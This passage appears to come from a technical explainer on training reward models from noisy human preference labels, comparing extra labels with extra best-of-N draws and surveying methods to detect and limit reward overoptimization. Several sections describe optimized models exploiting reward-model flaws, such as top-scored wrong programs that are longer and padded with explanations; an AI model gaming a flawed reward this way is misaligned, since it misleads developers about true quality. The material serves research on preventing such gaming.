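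New labels don't restore the lost differences in quality. If the spread in quality has halved, you have to average four raters' impressions to bring reliability back to 0.66. More pairs will also contain two equally good answers, which can train a reward model to favor something other than quality. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) gives an example from a method that retrains a reward model on its own rankings. "Color cinematography" and "Color motion-picture photography" were both correct answers to a question, with scores of 7.7 and 7.5. The method treated the higher-scoring answer as better and trained the reward model to widen the gap, which it could do only by learning to favor a particular wording. A person forced to choose between the two would usually add random error instead, but if most people like the same wording, their labels would also train the model to favor it.

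Fresh labels also don't correct a bias that the raters share. Finding such a bias takes a different kind of judgment. In the question-answering experiment, several readers with no time limit supplied the correct answers, so Wen, Zhong and colleagues could tell that their three-minute raters were often wrong. A developer could similarly have careful judges check a small sample of the current model's answers, and repeat the check as training proceeds.

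## Should one buy better labels or stop optimizing sooner?

Better labels are worth buying when random error limits the gain. It is better to stop sooner when the highest-scored answers are worse than those just below them. A developer needs to judge a sample of the highest-scored answers carefully to find out which problem they have.

### Three raters or 54 draws

Suppose people score a chatbot's answers directly, and one person's scores have a reliability of 0.40. Picking the best of 16 answers by those scores gains about 1.12 standard deviations of quality over a random answer. Averaging three raters' scores raises the reliability to 0.67, by the Spearman-Brown formula, and the gain to 1.44. A single rater could reach the same gain by scoring about 54 answers instead of 16.

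The two options need about the same amount of rating, 48 judgments against 54. Here are other ways to spend 48 judgments on one question:

| Raters per answer | Answers | Reliability | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 | 0.40 | 1.41 |
| 2 | 24 | 0.57 | 1.47 |
| 3 | 16 | 0.67 | 1.44 |
| 4 | 12 | 0.73 | 1.39 |
| 6 | 8 | 0.80 | 1.27 |

Two raters do best, but the first four rows are so close that the cost of generating answers would probably decide between them.

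With a reward model, the developer pays for labels once but for extra draws on every question. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a report on building a large preference dataset, puts the cost of labeling a pair at $0.10 to $0.70. At 40 cents per label, two more labels on each of 50,000 pairs cost $40,000. If a draw costs a tenth of a cent, the 38 extra draws cost 3.8 cents per question, so buying the labels is cheaper beyond about a million questions. This optimistically assumes that the reward model's reliability rises as much as the raters' does, even though a reward model also makes errors that cleaner labels don't remove.

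These gains hold only for independent, normally distributed errors. If the raters also shared a normally distributed bias unrelated to quality, both options would gain less, but by the same proportion. A flaw among the highest scores matters more, because extra draws make it worse. If the top 1% of answers by score are worthless, best-of-16 returns one 15% of the time and best-of-54 42% of the time. Better labels may not fix such a flaw.

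### More labels per pair or more pairs?

*Clean or Annotate* (2021) considers a budget of 12,000 labels, which can cover 12,000 examples once or 4,000 examples three times. Suppose a quarter of the labels are wrong, independently of one another. The majority of three is then wrong about 16% of the time. Since the number of labels a model needs grows with 1/(1 − 2e)², where e is the share that are wrong, one majority verdict is worth

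(1 − 2 × 0.156)² / (1 − 2 × 0.25)² = 1.9 single labels

The 4,000 examples would therefore be worth about 7,600 examples with one label each, well short of 12,000.

If new pairs cost nothing, it is better to label each pair once. But someone has to find a prompt and generate two answers, and some prompts are scarce. If preparing a pair costs as much as c labels, labeling each pair three times is better when 1.9/(c + 3) is greater than 1/(c + 1), that is, when c is above about 1.2.

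| Labels that are wrong | Majorities of three that are wrong | Value of a majority, in single labels | Three labels win if preparing a pair costs more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16% | 7% | 1.6 | 2.3 labels |
| 25% | 16% | 1.9 | 1.2 labels |
| 34% | 27% | 2.1 | 0.8 labels |

Repeated labels are thus most useful when raters are unreliable. In *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data*, Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar (2017) similarly proved that when worker quality exceeds a threshold, labeling many examples once is better than labeling fewer examples repeatedly. Their algorithm can estimate each worker's quality even when every example has only one label. They tested it on image labels, so the result may not carry over to preferences, where two raters can disagree without either being careless.

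More pairs help only if they add new information. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, adding 12 million uncurated pairs to a small starting set barely improved the reward model. Independent errors would have largely averaged out over so many pairs, which suggests that the extra pairs shared errors or mostly repeated what the model had already learned. Adding curated pairs kept improving the model. A model trained on 290,000 of them, 1.8% of the curated mixture, beat the best earlier open reward model, which was almost nine times its size. People fully checked fewer than 500,000 pairs, and software curated the rest.

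### Getting more from the labels one has

In July 2026, Huang and colleagues trained chatbots using their estimates of how accurate individual raters were in MultiPref and HelpSteer2. Their method replaces each majority vote with the most probable answer given the raters' estimated accuracy, and drops the comparison if that answer is a tie. It then gives more weight to comparisons on which reliable raters agree. It scores agreement from 0 to 1, with a unanimous vote scoring 1 and a three-to-two vote among equally reliable raters scoring 0.03. The weights vary less than these scores, since an evenly split comparison keeps at least half the weight of a unanimous one.

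The table shows how often the chatbots' answers beat those of a GPT-4 model on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark, adjusted for length. SimPO is a variant of DPO that doesn't compare the chatbot with its starting model.

| Chatbot, method and data | Before training | Standard training | With reliability weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, DPO, MultiPref | 30.3% | 35.6% | 38.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, DPO, MultiPref | 49.1% | 50.8% | 52.0% |
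| Llama 3 8B, DPO, HelpSteer2 | 30.3% | 28.8% | 31.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, DPO, HelpSteer2 | 49.1% | 44.3% | 46.4% |
| Llama 3 8B, SimPO, HelpSteer2 | 30.3% | 28.6% | 40.3% |

With DPO, weighting improves on standard training by 1 to 3 percentage points. On HelpSteer2, standard training made both chatbots worse, and weighting only partly reversed the decline in Qwen. On this benchmark, Qwen would have done better with no training on these labels than with either method.

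Most of the benefit seems to come from choosing the labels rather than weighting them. For Llama on MultiPref, the new labels alone raised the win rate to 37.5%, while the weights alone raised it to 35.8%. The method also labeled 29% of comparisons as ties, up from 12% under majority voting, so part of the gain may come from dropping comparisons with no clear winner. Dropping the comparisons raters said they were least confident about gave a win rate of only 36.1%. The method needs several labels per comparison, which few public datasets have.

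A different approach keeps every label and corrects for the chance that it is wrong. *CleanRM*, the method of Pan and colleagues, trains on labels that call a single response good or bad. It uses a small set of trusted labels to estimate how likely each response's label is to be wrong, then adjusts the training loss. If a label has a 25% chance of being wrong in either direction, the adjusted loss is

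1.5 × (loss if the label is right) − 0.5 × (loss if it is wrong)

A good response gets three "good" labels and one "bad" label out of every four. The adjusted loss, averaged over those four labels, equals the loss that a correct label would give. The correction removes the bias but not the uncertainty, so noisy data still require more labels.

Pan and colleagues set aside 5% of each dataset as trusted labels and corrupted the rest. On the helpfulness ratings in the original HelpSteer dataset, a reward model with no correction predicted the clean labels worse than a constant guess did. *CleanRM* explained 34% of their variance, compared with 29% for the best competing method and 10% for a version that assumed the same error rate for every response. On the safety dataset PKU-SafeRLHF, it raised the explained variance from 65% to 80%. Chatbots trained with that reward model also became safer;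 Qwen3-8B's safety score on the benchmark HarmBench, for example, rose from 0.67 to 0.79.

These experiments used simulated noise, and their trusted labels were correct by definition. If the people who supply the trusted labels like long answers as much as everyone else does, the correction will preserve that bias.

### Making the optimizer more cautious

A developer can rely less on scores that may be wrong instead of improving the labels. One way is to train several reward models and distrust answers on which they disagree. In Coste and colleagues' best-of-N experiments, this alone prevented overoptimization. In reinforcement learning, it reduced overoptimization, and adding a small penalty on KL divergence, with a weight of 0.01, eliminated it. With a single reward model, preventing overoptimization required a weight of 0.2, which lowered quality considerably.

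The results with human labels were less encouraging. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained five language models from scratch, each with a different random seed, then trained five reward models from each. The 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test pairs. Yet two reward models from different seeds picked different winners from the same 16 answers more than half the time. Combining reward models built from different language models worked better than combining those built from the same one, which shared more errors.

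Even the more varied groups of reward models shared some errors. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained summarizers for factual accuracy, the summaries became too short, and when they trained for overall quality, the summaries became too long. Chatbots trained to be helpful overused certain answer formats. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) explains why mathematically. As a group of reward models grows, the optimized model approaches the one that optimizing their average score would produce, including any bias in that average. The reversed labels in Coste and colleagues' experiment contained no such shared bias, which may be why combining scores seemed to fix the problem more completely there.

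Another cautious method penalizes unusual answers, on the theory that a reward model is least accurate on them. Yu and colleagues trained a small network to predict the reward model's internal representation of typical answers. When the prediction error is large, the answer is probably unlike those in the network's training data, so they subtract a multiple of the error from the answer's score. They trained the network only on answers to GSM8K, a set of school math problems, and tested it on GSM8K and two other benchmarks.

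| Benchmark | Reward model alone, best N | Reward model alone, N = 512 | With penalty, N = 512 | Penalty alone, N = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3% | 71.5% | 81.1% | 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5% | 8.5% | 10.1% | 11.9% |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3% | 1.7% | 11.0% | 22.1% |

The penalty improved on the reward model at N = 512 every time. But on MATH-500 and BigBench-Hard, stopping at the best N without a penalty would have been more accurate, and ignoring the reward model and picking the most typical answer did better than either. This reflects the weakness of the reward model as much as the strength of the penalty. With a better reward model, a penalty on unusual answers could also reject unusually good ones. Yu and colleagues make that objection to an earlier method that Audrey Huang and colleagues proposed in 2025, which limits how far the selected answers as a whole can drift from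 the model's usual ones.

A simpler option is to pick among the N answers at random, giving higher-scoring answers a higher probability. Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, found that this reduces overoptimization, especially when the reward model is poor. The developer still needs some measure of true quality to decide how strongly to favor high scores.

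### Finding where to stop

*HedgeTune*, a method by Khalaf and colleagues, calculates the stopping point from a sample of answers with both proxy scores and true-quality ratings. It has three steps:

1. Replace each proxy score with its rank u between 0 and 1, and record the average true quality q(u) at each rank.
2. Write down the slope of best-of-N's quality as N increases, which is the integral of q(u) × (1 + N × ln u) × u^(N−1) over all ranks.
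3. Find the N at which the slope is zero.

In the earlier example, where quality equals rank up to the 99th percentile and is zero above it, the optimal n for best-of-n is about 9.5. Best-of-9 and best-of-10 do equally well.

Khalaf and colleagues tested the method on 60,000 answers to one prompt, after making the highest proxy scores misleading. When 5% of answers had misleading scores, soft selection with a well-chosen setting achieved about 10% more true quality than best-of-N with about 50 or more draws. They also located the peaks of reward models trained with a quarter of the labels wrong.

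The method assumes that quality changes direction at most once, but it can do so more than once. A developer should therefore also plot quality at several values of N, in case the point of zero slope is a trough or a peak that isn't the highest. The true-quality ratings are the larger cost. Khalaf and colleagues suggest getting them once from a stronger but more expensive judge, which works only if that judge doesn't share the reward model's bias.

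### How often do real reward models need a cap?

Gui and colleagues tested 13 reward models on five tasks: math, science questions, general knowledge, Python programming and following instructions. They used public data with 32 answers to each prompt, and a program or answer key could check every answer. For each of the 65 combinations of model and task, they compared the four answers the model scored highest with the average of all 32. The top four were worse than average in only six combinations, all in programming.

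| Reward model | Correct program outscores a wrong one | Best N | Accuracy lost from best N to N = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eurus 7B | 54% | 2 | 5.9 points |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 51% | 2 | 4.3 points |
| Nemotron 340B | 48% | 1 | 7.6 points |
| InternLM2 1.8B | 46% | 1 | 4.5 points |
| InternLM2 7B | 45% | 1 | 17.1 points |
| Starling 7B | 39% | 1 | 16.5 points |

A best N of 1 means that the developer should not use the reward model for this task. Only Eurus showed a statistically clear rise followed by a fall. The wrong programs with top scores were about 13% longer than other wrong programs and more often included explanations.

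Rank accuracy, in the second column, would have been enough to detect most of these problems without a separate test of the top scores. Gui and colleagues split each set of prompts in half, chose a cap on N with one half, and measured its benefit on the other. Given one case where a cap clearly helped and one where it did not, their measure of the top scores identified the case where it helped 98.3% of the time. Rank accuracy did so 97.2% of the time, and the difference could be due to chance. The spread of the scores by itself was useless for telling the two cases apart.

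A reward model could still have high rank accuracy overall but rank the top answers badly. In the simulation, a signal with this flaw became harmful despite 83% rank accuracy. None of the 65 real combinations showed this problem, but the audit used 32 answers per prompt, so it couldn't detect flaws much rarer than one answer in 32.

Capping N raised accuracy by 0.85 percentage points on average over all 65 combinations, and by 9.2 points in the six bad ones. Those six account for nearly all of the average gain. Soft selection, tuned on the same data, gained 0.68 points over all combinations and 9.2 in the bad ones, so the choice between the two methods hardly matters.

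A cap that works for one chatbot may not work for another. The programs Eurus scored highest were 13 points more accurate than average when Llama 3 8B wrote them, but 13 points less accurate when Claude 3 Haiku did. How a developer presents the answers to the reward model can matter too. In a separate test with 256 answers to each math problem, accuracy did not clearly decline with any of four reward models when they were given the question and answer in the usual format. When one of them, Tulu 3 8B, was given only the answer, formatted as if the user had written it, accuracy peaked at N = 4 and then fell by 6 points.

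No test of this kind can guarantee that a larger N is safe. Suppose one answer in 100,000 gets an enormous score unrelated to its quality. At N = 32, this changes average quality by at most 0.03% of its range, which no realistic test would detect. At N = 100,000, at least one such answer appears 63% of the time and is selected. Gui and colleagues prove more generally that any quality curve measured up to some N is consistent with a later fall back to average. They advise never using an N larger than the number of answers per question in the test.

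### A procedure

1. **Estimate reliability.** Have two people label the same few hundred pairs, each made of two answers by the current model to the same question. With 400 pairs and 73% agreement, the reliability of the perceived difference could be anywhere from about 0.55 to 0.76, so small differences between groups of raters mean little. If reliability is low, and the same people often change their answers a few days later, more labels should help.
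2. **Estimate shared error.** Give a sample of the same pairs to careful judges who have more time and can check facts. If they often overrule choices on which the ordinary raters agreed, change the instructions or the raters before buying more labels.
3. **Measure quality among the top-scored answers.** Draw at least as many answers per question as the largest N under consideration. With 256 answers per question, about 98% of best-of-64 winners come from the 13 highest-scored. Judging those 13 and three random answers on each of 100 questions takes 1,600 careful judgments, while judging everything would take 25,600.
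4. **Set N or the KL divergence.** Choose N on half of the questions and confirm the gain on the other half. Stop where quality no longer rises enough to pay for the extra draws. In reinforcement learning, save the model at several levels of KL divergence, judge answers from each, and keep the best version.
5. **Recheck after training.** Repeat the first three steps on the trained model's answers before starting another round, because both the raters' reliability and the reward model's errors may have changed.
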